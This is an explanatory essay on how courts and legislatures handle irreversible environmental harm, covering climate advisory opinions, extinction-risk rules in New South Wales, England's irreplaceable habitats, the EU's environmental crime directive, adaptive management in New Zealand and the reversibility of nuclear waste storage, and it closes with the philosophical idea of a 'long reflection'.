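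The opinion also quotes a finding by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that many changes will be irreversible for centuries to millennia. The court used this finding to explain why states must consider future generations, for whom people alive now act as "trustees". But judges can use this idea only to interpret other rules, not to override them.

A state that breaks its obligations must first restore the earlier situation if it can, but the court recognized that this may be impossible because environmental harm is "often not easily reversible". In that case, the state must pay compensation if the claimant shows a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the unlawful conduct and the damage. That link will be difficult to prove for an island that blames its flooding on one distant country's emissions, though the court said it was not impossible.

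The opinion may matter most for decisions made before any emissions occur. The court said that a state may act unlawfully by granting licenses to explore for fossil fuels, if this is part of a failure to protect the climate, and may then have to revoke the unlawful measures. A national law that protects permits from later officials, like the US act of December 2026, would not excuse the state, because a state cannot use its own law to justify breaking international law. The court also said governments should assess particularly significant projects individually, including possible downstream effects. Two months before the opinion, the US Supreme Court had let an agency leave oil refining out of its study of a railway.

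Every state has a legal interest in these duties, so a state that has suffered no damage can still demand that another stop breaking them. It may claim reparation only for the benefit of the victims, and it can sue only in a court with jurisdiction over the other state.

In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights drew on the opinion when it decided *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway*, a case about licenses to explore for oil in the Barents Sea. It held that a state must assess a petroleum project's climate effects before approving it, including emissions from burning the fuel abroad. But it found that Norway had not violated the applicants' rights by issuing exploration licenses first, because Norway could still make the assessment before approving production. As in the US lease cases, the outcome depended on whether the government could still refuse the later step.

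### A norm that no treaty may override

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further. In January 2023, Chile and Colombia asked it what human rights law requires in the climate emergency. The court's answer, *The Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (OC-32/25), is dated May 29, 2025, and was released in early July. It declares a new peremptory norm, or rule of *jus cogens*, like the existing bans on genocide, slavery and torture. A treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void.

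According to Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* (2025), the majority prohibited human activity that "may irreversibly affect the interdependence and vital balance of the common ecosystem" on which life depends. The word "may" means a risk is enough. "Common ecosystem" and "vital balance" suggest damage on a very large scale, and some commentators, including Verfassungsblog (2025), describe the norm as a ban on "massive and irreversible" damage. Drying out one wetland on the Danube would probably not qualify. The quoted wording does not specify how long damage must last to be irreversible.

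The Inter-American Court reasoned that people cannot enjoy rights the law already treats as fundamental unless the ecosystem that supports life survives. It concluded that the prohibitions protecting that ecosystem are "of peremptory importance", in a passage quoted by ELAW, a network of environmental lawyers. It also relied on the principle of effectiveness, which requires judges to interpret rights so that they work in practice. The court drew its evidence of danger from climate science. CEJIL's *The Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the Climate Emergency* (2025), a summary by a human rights group that took part in the proceedings, reports the court's warning that warming above 1.5°C could trigger tipping points with irreversible effects.

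I-CONnect's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* notes that the seven judges were divided on some of the most ambitious points in the opinion, which also recognized that nature has rights of its own.

Scholars have debated the norm's importance and its legal basis. Columbia Law School calls the opinion the first in which an international court explicitly recognized such a norm, and Verfassungsblog's *From Awas Tingni to Advisory Opinion 32/25* (2026) lists it among several "structural shifts" in environmental law. A Verfassungsblog commentary calls the finding the opinion's "most legally audacious", judged by the formal sources of international law. The usual test for a peremptory norm is whether states as a whole accept that they may never depart from it. In 2022 the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on the subject, published a list of eight accepted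 examples, none of which concerned the environment.

The list was not meant to be complete. In 1976 a draft by the same commission had already given massive pollution of the atmosphere or the seas as an example of an international crime, though the commission later dropped that category. But showing that people need a norm in order to enjoy their other rights does not replace evidence that states accept it. People also need food to enjoy their other rights, and nobody concludes that every rule about the food supply is peremptory.

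The new norm differs from the duty that the International Court of Justice described in several ways.

| | Duty to prevent significant harm | Peremptory norm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Significant harm to the environment | Irreversible effects on the balance of the common ecosystem |
| What a state must do | Use all the means at its disposal | Avoid the conduct |
| Do its wealth and capacity matter? | Yes | Apparently not |
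| Can it plead necessity? | Yes, under strict conditions | No |
| Effect on a conflicting treaty | The treaty usually remains valid | The treaty is void |

An absolute ban is easiest to apply when one actor could cause the damage alone, for example by clearing much of the Amazon. It is harder to apply to climate change, which many actors cause together. If 10,000 equally polluting power stations would together push the climate past a tipping point, a ban on every contribution would forbid them all, including the only power station in a poor country. Limiting the ban to conduct that would be decisive by itself would leave all of them permitted. Due diligence avoids this problem because it can require more from richer countries and larger polluters. Judges could apply the Inter-American Court's norm to a state's energy policy as a whole, but they would still have to decide how large a contribution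 is too large.

Before the opinion, the legal scholar Dinah Shelton had proposed a more flexible duty in her *Written Observations* to the same court (Shelton, 2023). She argued that each generation holds the planet's resources in trust for the next. Development could continue, but the present generation should minimize or avoid long-term and irreversible damage. A duty to minimize damage allows some permanent loss where the alternative is worse, which a peremptory ban may not.

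OC-32/25 has the most influence in the Latin American and Caribbean countries that accept the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction, where the court expects national judges to take its interpretations into account. The United States and Canada never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights. A peremptory norm would bind them anyway, but whether a norm is peremptory depends on whether states in general accept it as one. The International Court of Justice gave its own opinion less than three weeks after the release of OC-32/25 and did not declare any peremptory norm.

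## When does the law forbid irreversible harm outright?

The Inter-American Court declared a ban on irreversible damage to the ecosystem that supports life, but it did not say how to recognize such damage. A legislature that wants a working ban has to be more exact, because officials must know which applications to refuse. The Australian state of New South Wales (NSW) gives officials criteria for judging each project. England has a list of habitats. The European Union's criminal law sets a threshold of damage that prosecutors and judges apply after the harm has happened. All of these rules have exceptions, some of them large.

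### Extinction risk in New South Wales

Most developers in New South Wales who harm wildlife can pay to make up for it. The *Biodiversity Conservation Act 2016* requires a developer to take all reasonable measures to avoid the harm, then reduce what remains, and then compensate for the rest. Compensation usually means buying "biodiversity credits", which landowners earn by managing other land for conservation. A developer can also pay into a state fund, and a public trust must then arrange the compensation.

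Under the act, a council "must refuse" consent to an ordinary developer if it believes the development is likely to have "serious and irreversible impacts on biodiversity values". The council considers the harm that would remain after the developer's efforts to avoid and reduce it, but ignores any credits bought to offset it. A developer may therefore avoid refusal by moving a road to save a rare orchid, but not by offering to protect orchids somewhere else.

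The phrase has "and" where the state's precautionary principle, which Preston applied in *Telstra*, has "or". But councils don't test the two words separately, because the NSW Government (2017) defined the whole phrase in a regulation. An impact is serious and irreversible if it is likely to contribute significantly to the risk that a threatened species or ecological community will become extinct, for one of four reasons:

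1. The species or community is already declining rapidly, and the development will cause a further decline.
2. Its population is very small, and the development will make it smaller.
3. It lives in a very limited area, and the development will affect its habitat there.
4. It is unlikely to respond to efforts to improve its habitat, so nobody can replace the members it loses.

According to NSW Government guidance, these principles broadly follow the criteria that the International Union for Conservation of Nature uses to assess extinction risk. The first three measure how close the species already is to extinction, and only the fourth is about whether people can repair the damage. The regulation avoids most of the questions about time, cost and substitutes that make "irreversible" hard to define, because it specifies extinction as the one irreversible event to prevent and bases the test on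 how much closer a project would bring it.

The scientific judgment is divided among a committee, a specialist and the council. The committee of 11 scientists decides which species are threatened. The minister appoints them but cannot tell them what to decide. A specialist hired by the developer surveys the site and reports on the likely effects, but "does not provide an opinion" on whether they are serious and irreversible, according to the NSW Government's (2024) advice to councils. The council makes that decisive finding, which keeps it out of the hands of the developer's consultant but leaves it to councillors and planners who may know much less about the species. The state environment department's 24-page *Guidance on serious and irreversible impacts* (NSW DCCEEW) is meant to help them.

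### Koala trees and a fence

The criteria are hard to meet, as the developer McCloy's dispute with Lismore City Council showed in 2023. McCloy wanted to build a housing subdivision at Goonellabah, in the north of the state, and to remove about 20 trees that koalas feed on. The site also had hairy joint grass, a threatened plant. The council refused, and McCloy appealed to the Land and Environment Court, where the council argued that the impacts on both species were serious and irreversible.

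Commissioner Chilcott disagreed. Marsdens Law Group, the council's lawyers, quotes his reasons in its *Case Note* (2023). Felling the trees would undoubtedly affect the local koalas, but it was "unlikely to lead to the extinction of this species", which still lived across a much wider area. The subdivision would significantly affect the grass at the site, but the grass would remain widespread in the state.

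Chilcott seems to require too much in his sentence about the koalas. The regulation refers to a significant contribution to the *risk* of extinction, as he had noted a few paragraphs earlier, and a project can add to that risk without being likely to wipe out the species. The result would probably have been the same, since 20 trees are a tiny part of the koala's habitat. But almost every housing project affects only a tiny part of the habitat of any widespread animal. Suppose 10,000 plants of some species remain, and 200 landowners each want to remove 50. Each can truthfully say that 0.5% of the population is not significant, but together they would remove every plant. The principle about small populations would protect the species only after most of the plants were gone.

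McCloy still lost because the developer had not assessed the harm properly and there were doubts about the drainage. The plans showed another 11 koala trees as retained, but Chilcott accepted the evidence of the council's tree expert that footpaths, sewers and earthworks would kill them. The ordinary power of refusal, rather than the absolute ban, protected the koalas, because a council can refuse a bad project without finding an extinction risk.

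In *Alvares v The Hills Shire Council* (2025), the ban applied to a much smaller proposal. According to the law firm CBP (2025), the owner wanted to change an existing consent to replace two boundary fences. The biodiversity report for the original application had found unacceptable impacts on two native vegetation communities, and the site had since irreversibly lost 0.17 hectares of an endangered community.

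A fence could raise this issue because the act requires the council to assess the whole development as it would be after the change. If the council would have had to refuse that development as a new application, it must refuse the change. The rule stops a developer from getting consent for a small project and then enlarging it in steps. In a case like this one, it can also produce an odd result, because refusing the fence doesn't bring back plants that are already gone.

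### England's list of irreplaceable habitats

English planning rules protect certain places whether or not a species is in danger. The UK Government's *How to treat irreplaceable habitat for biodiversity net gain* defines a habitat as irreplaceable if nobody can create it, or if it would take "a very long time" to recover its normal ecological function. This may be because of its age, uniqueness, species diversity or rarity.

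That definition would leave planners to argue about how long is very long. The UK Government's *Biodiversity Gain Requirements (Irreplaceable Habitat) Regulations 2024* (2024) avoids the argument by listing eight habitats:

- ancient woodland;
- ancient and veteran trees;
- blanket bog, a layer of peat that covers whole hillsides;
- lowland fens;
- limestone pavements, which are expanses of bare, fissured rock;
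- coastal sand dunes;
- spartina saltmarsh swards, where cord-grass grows on tidal mud;
- Mediterranean saltmarsh scrub.

Ancient woodland means land that has been continuously wooded since at least 1600. The date is arbitrary, but a planner with old maps can often apply it without deciding how quickly a forest recovers. With a similar rule, American agencies that disagreed about whether felled old growth was irreversibly lost could have answered immediately. The category includes plantations on ancient sites, so conifers planted in the 1960s can qualify if the land has been wooded for long enough.

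The list still leaves some room for expert judgment. A veteran tree may qualify because it has "significant decay features", a large girth for its species and site, or a high value for rare fungi and insects, and ecologists can disagree about all of these. Dead trees also count, because they stay valuable to wildlife for decades.

The regulations do not themselves forbid building on these habitats. As the UK Government explains in a note to them, they adjust a separate rule that requires developers to increase the biodiversity value of their sites, normally by 10%. A developer who destroys a bog cannot satisfy that rule by planting enough hedges to raise the total score, and must agree on specific compensation instead.

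The National Planning Policy Framework (December 2024), the government's policy for planning authorities, instructs them to refuse development that would destroy or damage irreplaceable habitats unless there are "wholly exceptional reasons" and a suitable compensation plan. Its description of these habitats is open-ended. It mentions salt marsh in general, while the regulations list only two kinds, so a marsh may be irreplaceable under the framework but not under the regulations. Defra, the environment department, announced the regulations' list in *Irreplaceable habitats and BNG* (2023). It said it had chosen a list already in use to give developers certainty at first, and promised a consultation on a fuller definition in late 2024. The official guidance for major infrastructure applications from November 2, 2026 still relies on the 2024 list.

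### How exceptional is "wholly exceptional"?

Until 2018 the framework's exception was easier to meet. An authority could allow the loss if the need for the development in that place, and its benefits, "clearly outweigh the loss". In 2013 the Communities Secretary used that test to let a company extend Hermitage Quarry, near Maidstone in Kent, into more than 30 hectares of Oaken Wood. The wood stood on an ancient site, but much of it was planted sweet chestnut. The quarry produced ragstone, which builders need to repair historic churches and castles in the region, and he decided the need for the stone outweighed the loss of the wood.

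Under the present wording, a good case for a quarry should not be enough, because few of the many quarries with a good case are wholly exceptional. But a footnote gives, as an example of what might qualify, infrastructure projects where the "public benefit would clearly outweigh the loss or deterioration of habitat", which is close to the old test. A strict reading would limit the exception to projects comparable to a national railway, while a looser one would restore the old weighing exercise for any project that an authority classes as infrastructure.

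The policy is also less binding than the NSW ban. A planning authority in England must take the framework into account but may depart from it for good reasons, and ministers can rewrite it without new legislation. In NSW, a council that finds a serious and irreversible impact must refuse the development.

### Irreversible damage as a crime

The EU's 2024 directive on environmental crime uses irreversibility to decide how severely to punish someone. It requires member states to make about twenty kinds of unlawful conduct criminal, such as discharging pollutants or trading in protected animals. An intentional offense becomes a more serious, "qualified" one if it causes damage of the following kinds:

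| What the offender harms | Harm required |
|---|---|
| An ecosystem of considerable size or environmental value | Destruction, or widespread and substantial damage that is irreversible or long-lasting |
| A habitat within a protected site | The same |
| The quality of air, soil or water | Widespread and substantial damage that is irreversible or long-lasting |

National law must set a maximum prison sentence of at least eight years for a qualified offense. The directive's preamble compares some of these offenses to "ecocide", a name campaigners use for the worst environmental crimes.

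Damage doesn't have to be irreversible to qualify. Long-lasting damage is enough, so a prosecutor who can show that a river will be poisoned for thirty years doesn't have to prove that it will never recover. Permanent damage that is neither widespread nor substantial doesn't count, unless it amounts to the destruction of a valuable ecosystem or a protected habitat. The directive also lists reversibility among the factors for deciding whether damage is substantial, so the same evidence can help show both that damage is irreversible and that it is substantial.

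The directive does not say how many years "long-lasting" means. France had already set a minimum of seven years when it created its own offense of ecocide in 2021. A number makes the law more predictable, and this matters more in criminal law than in planning rules because people should be able to know in advance what could lead to prison. But a court still has to forecast recovery. Even if it knows exactly how much acid a company released, it may have to rely on biologists to estimate when the fish will return.

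A permit usually protects the holder, because the directive covers only unlawful conduct. It gives no protection if the holder obtained it by fraud, corruption, extortion or coercion, or if it is in "manifest breach" of the relevant legal requirements. A company that destroys a wetland with a valid permit therefore commits no crime under the directive, even if the loss is permanent. The directive adds a penalty for people who ignore the permit system, but it does not specify which permits officials must refuse.

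Member states had until May 21, 2026 to put the directive into national law, except for Denmark and Ireland, which it does not bind. The European Court of Justice held in *Kolpinghuis Nijmegen* (1987) that a directive cannot create or increase criminal liability until a state has passed a law to carry it out. So a polluter in a country that misses the deadline faces only the older national offenses, which differ widely. Belgium, for example, included a crime of ecocide in its new criminal code in 2024.

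### Australia's "unacceptable impacts"

The NSW ban covers decisions under state planning law. Projects that threaten nationally protected species or places also need approval under the Australian Government's *Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999*. For most of that act's history, the federal environment minister could approve almost any loss after considering it. Parliament changed this in late 2025 with the Environment Protection Reform Act, which introduced the term "unacceptable impact" for an impact that the decision-maker must not normally approve.

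The reform defines unacceptable impacts separately for each kind of protected matter. For a threatened species, they are mainly impacts that seriously harm its viability, including serious damage to irreplaceable habitat that it needs to survive in the wild. The definition combines the NSW approach, which considers the future of the species, with the English approach, which considers whether the place can be replaced. It may also share the weakness of the koala case, because one project seldom threatens the viability of a widespread species.

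The rule's strictness will depend on documents that officials were still writing in 2026. When the government compiled the amended act in December 2025, it expected some provisions to start on July 1, 2026 and had no date for the others. In June 2026 the Environmental Defenders Office (2026), a public-interest law group, was commenting on draft regulations and on a consultation paper about guidance for unacceptable impacts. The paper also covered "minor or preparatory works", the kind of early activity that section 7(d) restricts in American law.

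One draft national standard also refers to "repairable" impacts, such as one that occurs only during construction. Noise and dust end when construction does, but bulldozers also do most of their permanent damage in that period. The conservation group Friends of Grasslands marked up the draft to say that the standard "requires" protection rather than "aims to ensure" it. The change matters legally because, under the original wording, a decision-maker can let a species decline and still claim to have aimed to protect it.

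### What each method misses

Suppose a builder wants to clear two hectares for houses. The rules would treat three possible sites very differently.

| What grows on the site | NSW criteria | English list | EU threshold, if the clearing is illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodland from before 1600, of a common type and with common species | Probably allow, with credits | Refuse, unless the reasons are wholly exceptional | Possibly a qualified offense, depending on the wood's value |
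| A meadow with a quarter of the world's remaining plants of one orchid | Probably refuse | Not on the list, though other wildlife rules may apply | Possibly a qualified offense, for the same reason |
| Thirty-year-old pines with common species | Allow | Not on the list | Probably no qualified offense |

The list is the most predictable for a buyer, who can look up ancient woodland on a map before paying for the land. Under the NSW criteria, the buyer needs a survey to find the orchid and then an opinion on how much its loss would matter, which costs more and can still end in court. The EU threshold is hardest to apply in advance, because nobody knows exactly how far pollution will spread or how long it will last.

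A list also protects only what its drafters thought to include. If botanists discovered a habitat in England that took a thousand years to form, ministers would have to amend the regulations to add it, though a planner could still treat it as irreplaceable under the framework's looser definition. NSW has a faster procedure for species. Its scientists can provisionally list a species on an emergency basis if it is newly discovered, rediscovered after being presumed extinct, or under immediate threat of extinction. The listing lasts up to two years while they study the species properly.

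The NSW criteria cover only losses that threaten a species or ecological community with extinction. A field can lose its soil permanently without any listed plant or animal coming closer to extinction. In its *Submission on the Serious and Irreversible Impacts Guidance* (2021), the Environmental Defenders Office, a law group, asked for the rules to recognize the connection between healthy soil and productive land. The EU threshold directly covers damage to soil, air and water, but only if the damage is widespread.

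Every method leaves some discretion. In NSW, councils judge what is "significant"; in England, ecologists judge whether a tree is a veteran; and in the EU, judges decide what "widespread" means. England's approach has the advantage of separating the mostly factual question about the site, which experts answer, from the politically difficult question of whether the reasons are exceptional enough. NSW combines the two, so a council that badly wants new houses can reach the result it prefers by finding that the impact is not quite significant, and outsiders will have trouble telling that decision from a scientific one.

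### Who can set the ban aside

The biggest exception in NSW is for "State significant" projects, which include large mines, hospitals and major infrastructure. The deciding authority must consider serious and irreversible impacts and look for further ways to reduce them, but may still approve the project. Public authorities carrying out their own works have similar freedom. A coal mine can therefore be approved despite such impacts, while a housing estate that would cause them must be refused even if it clears one-fiftieth as much land.

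One argument for this is that a state may need a hospital or a rail line more than it needs to avoid every extinction risk, and that a government that answers to voters across the state is better placed to make that choice than a local council. The argument is stronger for hospitals than for mines. If the purpose is to allow losses that serve an essential public need, a test of public need would do this better than a category based largely on a project's type and size.

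The minister can get around the ban in two other ways. One is to exempt an application, or a class of applications, from the biodiversity report and therefore from mandatory refusal. The minister may do this to speed up work connected with a natural disaster, or in "exceptional circumstances", and must publish the order with reasons. The other is to certify an area for future development. Before doing so, the minister must consider serious and irreversible impacts, but does not have to refuse because of them. Once the land is certified, nobody has to assess how each new building there affects biodiversity, so the ban will not stop a new house even if ecologists find a rare frog on the land ten years later. Certification does at least allow the government to consider the combined effect of hundreds of houses, which Lismore's council could not do when it had one subdivision before it.

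The Australian reform lets the minister approve a project with unacceptable impacts if it is in the national interest, for example for defense or security. The US Endangered Species Committee has a similar power, but the Australian minister can act alone. In England every planning authority can use the exception, and Parliament can also authorize a project, such as a high-speed railway, by passing an act for it.

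A law without any exceptions would probably not last long, as Congress showed when it exempted Tellico Dam. But exceptions differ in how openly decision-makers must acknowledge the loss they allow. An NSW minister who exempts an application has to name the ground and defend it in public, while a council that finds an extinction risk "not significant" can approve the same loss without acknowledging an exception.

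## Can a risky project be allowed if it can be undone?

Officials usually refuse a project or grant it an exception in a single decision, before anyone knows what the project will do. They can instead approve it in stages, watch what happens, and keep the power to cut it back or stop it, which environmental lawyers call adaptive management. This is most useful when nobody can get the missing information without starting the project. A Canadian court that upheld the approval of a winter snow road through a national park wrote that adaptive management counters the "potentially paralysing effects" of the precautionary principle. The court also noted that the road was highly reversible.

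The risk is that a developer gets its permit and the harm later proves permanent. In a case about a limestone quarry, Preston warned that adaptive management is not a "suck it and see" approach. Officials have to set the goal in advance, then use monitoring to decide when to change the methods.

### Salmon in the Marlborough Sounds

New Zealand King Salmon wanted nine new farms in the Marlborough Sounds, a group of drowned valleys at the top of the South Island. Salmon excrete nitrogen, which feeds algae. A board of inquiry thought that a shift to nutrient-rich (eutrophic) water would be an ecological disaster, although most of the experts considered such a shift unlikely. The experts agreed that they had too little data on existing water quality. The company had also modeled only its initial feed levels, although it was seeking approval for almost double. The board was "somewhat astounded"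 by this, but it approved four farms and refused five.

Sustain Our Sounds, a local group, argued that the board should have refused until it had the data. The Supreme Court of New Zealand, in *Sustain Our Sounds Incorporated v The New Zealand King Salmon Company Limited* (2014), disagreed and let three of the farms proceed. In a separate judgment released at the same time, it ruled out the fourth.

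The court began with a threshold question. Before officials even consider adaptive management, they need enough evidence for "reasonable assurance" that it will reduce the uncertainty and control the remaining risk. They then weigh the gravity of the risk, the importance of the activity, the degree of uncertainty, and how far adaptive management would reduce the risk and the uncertainty. The court called this last factor the vital one, and assessed it with four tests that the board had drawn from earlier cases:

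1. There will be good baseline information about the environment.
2. The conditions provide for effective monitoring, using appropriate indicators.
3. Thresholds trigger remedial action before the effects become overly damaging.
4. Any effects can be remedied before they become irreversible.

The farms did not have good baseline data, which the court said officials would normally need before they started. The court instead accepted a promise to collect the data, because the conditions gave that promise some force. An independent person had to monitor the water for one or two years and report to a panel of experts and the district council. The company could not put any structure in the water until the council approved the report. The board also had modeling of the initial feed levels. This modeling probably overestimated the nitrogen because it left out natural processes that remove nitrogen.

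Each year an independent person would report on the farm's effects, and the panel would review the report. The company could not increase the feed unless the council approved the report.

**Thresholds.** At the Waitata farm, the company could start with 3,000 tonnes of feed a year and add up to 1,000 tonnes at a time, to a ceiling of 6,000. Before each increase it had to spend at least three years at the existing level and meet every environmental standard, so reaching the ceiling would take at least nine years. If monitoring showed too much enrichment, the company had to cut the feed or, in serious cases, remove fish. The board insisted that a significant movement toward eutrophic water should be enough to trigger action. But because nutrient levels vary so much naturally, it could not yet set numerical limits for water quality, so it set objectives in words and left the numbers for later.

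One of the company's experts expected the tides to flush the Sounds and restore the water soon after the farms closed. An independent expert thought the damage might be difficult to reverse. The board never expressly chose between these views. The court inferred that the board must have been satisfied about reversibility, because it had accepted the conditions as precautionary.

That inference is the weakest part of the judgment, because a plan to stop and repair the damage works only if the damage can be repaired. The court could consider only errors of law, so it ruled that the board was entitled to approve the farms without deciding whether they were safe. For the same reason, it did not examine the group's doubts about whether anyone would enforce the conditions.

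The court also recognized that adaptive management has limits. Even a small remaining risk of wiping out an endangered species may rule out this approach, while a larger risk of less serious harm may not.

### Iron sand and dolphins

Seven years later the same court considered a much larger project. Trans-Tasman Resources wanted to mine iron sand from 66 square kilometers of seabed off Taranaki, on the west coast of the North Island. The company would dig up as much as 50 million tonnes a year, keep about a tenth, and return the rest to the sea, creating a plume of sediment. A four-member committee split evenly, and the chair used a casting vote to approve the mine for 35 years.

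Under New Zealand's statute for its offshore waters, officials must consider adaptive management before they refuse most activities for lack of information. But they may not use it for discharges of harmful substances, which included the mine's returned sediment. Environmental groups argued that adaptive management means "courting a material risk of harm" to learn from it. On that view the prohibition makes sense, but it also rules out a small trial that might have supplied the missing information.

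The High Court canceled the mining company's approval because it thought the conditions amounted to adaptive management. The Supreme Court disagreed on that point in *Trans-Tasman Resources Limited v Taranaki-Whanganui Conservation Board* (2021). It asked whether monitoring could change the "consent envelope", meaning the limits on what the company may do. King Salmon's limits could change because good monitoring results allowed more feed. The mining company could adjust its methods to stay within its sediment limits, but those limits would not change once mining began, and it had to stop if it could not meet them, as any permit holder would. Justice Susan Glazebrook agreed, though she thought the conditions might still fall within the spirit of the prohibition.

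The court still ruled unanimously against the company. The statute required the committee to "favour caution and environmental protection" when information was uncertain, and very little was known about the seabirds and marine mammals in the area. The committee had made it a condition that the mine cause no adverse effects "at a population level", but left the company to work out the indicators later. Justice Ellen France, writing for herself and Justice William Young, objected that nobody could tell whether the death of one Hector's dolphin would breach this condition or whether it would take ten. Even a very small loss could be disastrous for a critically endangered dolphin.

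The judges did not apply the four tests from the salmon case, but the two projects compare roughly as follows.

| Test | Salmon farms | Seabed mine |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Poor, but with cautious modeling of the first stage | Poor for seabirds and marine mammals |
| Monitoring | Yearly reports that the council must approve | Continuous, under a plan that counts as certified if officials do not respond within 30 working days |
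| Thresholds | Set standards for enrichment, with numbers for water quality to follow | Numbers for sediment, but none for animal populations |
| Remedy in time | Probable, though experts disagreed | Doubtful for the rarest dolphins |

The mine would probably have failed the last two tests even if the law had allowed adaptive management. Under the offshore statute, the salmon company could not have raised its feed in steps, and its plan to gather baseline data after approval might also have failed. Three of the five judges in the mining case held that gathering baseline data after approval had wrongly deprived the public of a say on a fundamental part of the application. The other two disagreed because the mining company had included draft plans in its application.

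The same three judges also held that officials must refuse a discharge if they cannot protect the environment from "material harm". Harm that the company will repair within a reasonable time may not count as material, so a project that causes reversible harm can still be allowed, but the company must show before the discharge begins that the harm will be repaired. The court sent the application back to the committee. According to the Supreme Court of New Zealand's press summary, Glazebrook, who had written the salmon judgment, would not have sent it back, because the best available information did not justify approval.

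### Nuclear waste that someone could take back

A salmon farmer can remove the fish within weeks. A nuclear waste repository is harder to undo, because it is meant to isolate the waste permanently and engineers eventually have to seal it. France plans to bury its most dangerous waste about 500 meters down in clay near Bure, in the east of the country, in a project called Cigéo.

French law requires the repository to be reversible. Article L. 542-10-1 of the environment code defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository in stages, or to reconsider earlier choices and manage the waste differently. The law firm Soulier Avocats (2023) lists the means as progressive construction, adaptable design and flexible operation, with the possibility of retrieving waste already stored. The retrieval period must be consistent with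 the strategy for operating and closing the site.

Retrievability, the ability to take the waste out again, is therefore only one part of reversibility. If a later government stopped using nuclear power, it could decide not to dig the remaining tunnels without removing any waste.

The permit must set a minimum reversibility period of at least 100 years. Officials must review how the reversibility principle is working at least every five years, and only Parliament can authorize final closure. Operation must begin with a pilot phase that includes trial retrievals.

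Some of the waste will stay dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Opponents, including the local association Meuse nature environnement, argued that the law violated the constitution because it did not guarantee reversibility after the first hundred years. The Conseil constitutionnel, in *Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC du 27 octobre 2023* (2023), stated a new duty for legislators. When they adopt measures that could seriously and lastingly harm the environment, they must ensure that meeting present needs does not compromise the ability of future generations and other peoples to meet their own needs, and must preserve those groups' freedom of choice. The Conseil upheld the law because it found the safeguards sufficient.

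The ruling gives future generations constitutional protection, but it does not let them keep every option forever. This limit makes sense because keeping a repository open obliges later generations to ventilate, repair and guard it. If they abandoned it during a war, it could be more dangerous than one already sealed.

In December 2023 the Conseil d'État held that Cigéo met the reversibility requirement. Its English summary, *Storage of radioactive waste*, explains that environmental groups had asked the court to annul the declaration that the project was in the public interest. The court refused, noting that several laws since 1991 had established deep disposal as the permanent solution.

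Andra, the national waste agency, applied for permission to create the repository in January 2023. Global Chance (2024), a French association that studies energy policy, reported that the nuclear safety bodies were reviewing the application and that authorization might come around 2026–27, after further consultations. The government had not authorized the repository by February 2026, when a public debate on the national waste plan was receiving submissions about the project.

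The United States has a narrower rule. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act requires a repository's design to permit retrieval of spent fuel during "an appropriate period of operation" for safety or environmental reasons, or to recover valuable material. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's general rule, operators must be able to begin retrieving any or all of the waste at any time up to 50 years after they start putting it in, unless the commission sets a different period. Retrieval may take about as long as building and filling the site did. If that took 30 years, a retrieval that began in year 50 could last until year 80.

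| | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What must remain possible | Changing the plan, including retrieval | Retrieval |
| Minimum period | 100 years | Normally 50 years from the first waste |
| Who approves final closure | Parliament | The nuclear regulator |

The American rule is easier to check, because engineers can test whether a design lets them remove a container. The French rule covers more decisions that a later generation might want to change, but it is harder to tell when a project has broken it.

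### When the way back costs too much

A group from the Université de Pau et des Pays de l'Adour (2026) made that objection in the public debate, arguing that no concrete measure lets anyone verify that Cigéo is reversible. As a result, they argued, Parliament may lack the information to judge its reversibility, and courts may lack objective criteria. The hundred-year minimum and the trial retrievals partly address this objection. But the law ties the period for retrieving waste to the strategy for closing the site, and it sets no limit on the cost of retrieval.

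A government may have the legal right and the equipment to reverse a project and still decide that doing so would cost too much. Suppose that retrieving some waste would cost €4 billion, and engineers discover a flaw that will probably do €3 billion of damage. A government that compared only these figures would leave the waste where it was. In practice, the right to retrieve would protect people only from harm worth more than €4 billion.

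France has already had this problem with chemical waste. In the 1990s the state authorized StocaMine, a company in Alsace, to store hazardous industrial waste in a former potash mine, on condition that the storage was reversible. About 44,000 tonnes were underground when a fire broke out in 2002. Workers later removed some of it, mainly waste containing mercury, but the government decided to seal in the rest, partly because the mine was deforming and removal would endanger the workers. A judge in Strasbourg suspended that decision in November 2023, relying on the constitutional ruling about future generations. The court allowed the sealing in 2025.

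A regulator can make reversal more likely by collecting money for restoration in advance. In the seabed-mining case, the committee required NZ$500 million of insurance but no bond, which is money or a guarantee that pays for restoration if the company does not. New Zealand's Supreme Court held that the committee should have explained why insurance was enough. The policy covered unplanned events, and opponents pointed out that it would not help if the company went bankrupt or failed to restore the seabed.

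Officials who keep the power to restrict a project may still be reluctant to use it, as with the oil leases. The salmon board was less sure of the wider effects after 20 years, but it chose 35-year permits because 20-year permits would have reduced the company's return by a quarter. The council can review the conditions, but any cut would fall on a company that had invested expecting to operate for 35 years.

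Preston observed that adaptive management is "frequently invoked but less often implemented in practice", and research on conservation and fisheries supports him. The ecologist Carl Walters wrote in 2007 that most of more than 100 attempts never led to an experimental management program, and that the few that did had serious problems with monitoring. In 2013 Martin Westgate and colleagues found 54 projects in the scientific literature that claimed to practice adaptive management, but only 13 had published monitoring data from it. Both reviews are evidence that managers often fail to carry out the method. Neither counted how often a regulator cut back or stopped a development because of monitoring results, so they don't measure how well adaptive management protects the environment when a regulator enforces it.

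## What do these rules suggest for a guardian that may block only irreversible acts?

Officials who license a salmon farm or a nuclear waste store have to ask whether anyone could undo the project later. Some philosophers think humanity should ask the same question about its whole future. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposed a strategy in three stages. Humanity would first achieve what he called existential security by reducing the risks that could destroy civilization or permanently ruin its prospects, and keeping those risks low. It would then enter a "long reflection" to work out what kind of future would be best, and only afterward try to bring that future about.

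William MacAskill, another philosopher who promoted the idea, described it in interviews that MichaelA collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). In one he imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years what is valuable, and in another he suggested a million years. If people can live on Earth for another billion years, 10,000 years is 0.001% of that time. He wanted "as little locked in as possible" in the meantime. He also thought it would be reckless to tell an intelligent machine to find out what was right and then do it. AI systems could supply arguments, but people would make the judgments. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from the research organization Forethought, he treats the long reflection as one version of a wider idea, a society on course for a very good future without having decided what that future is.

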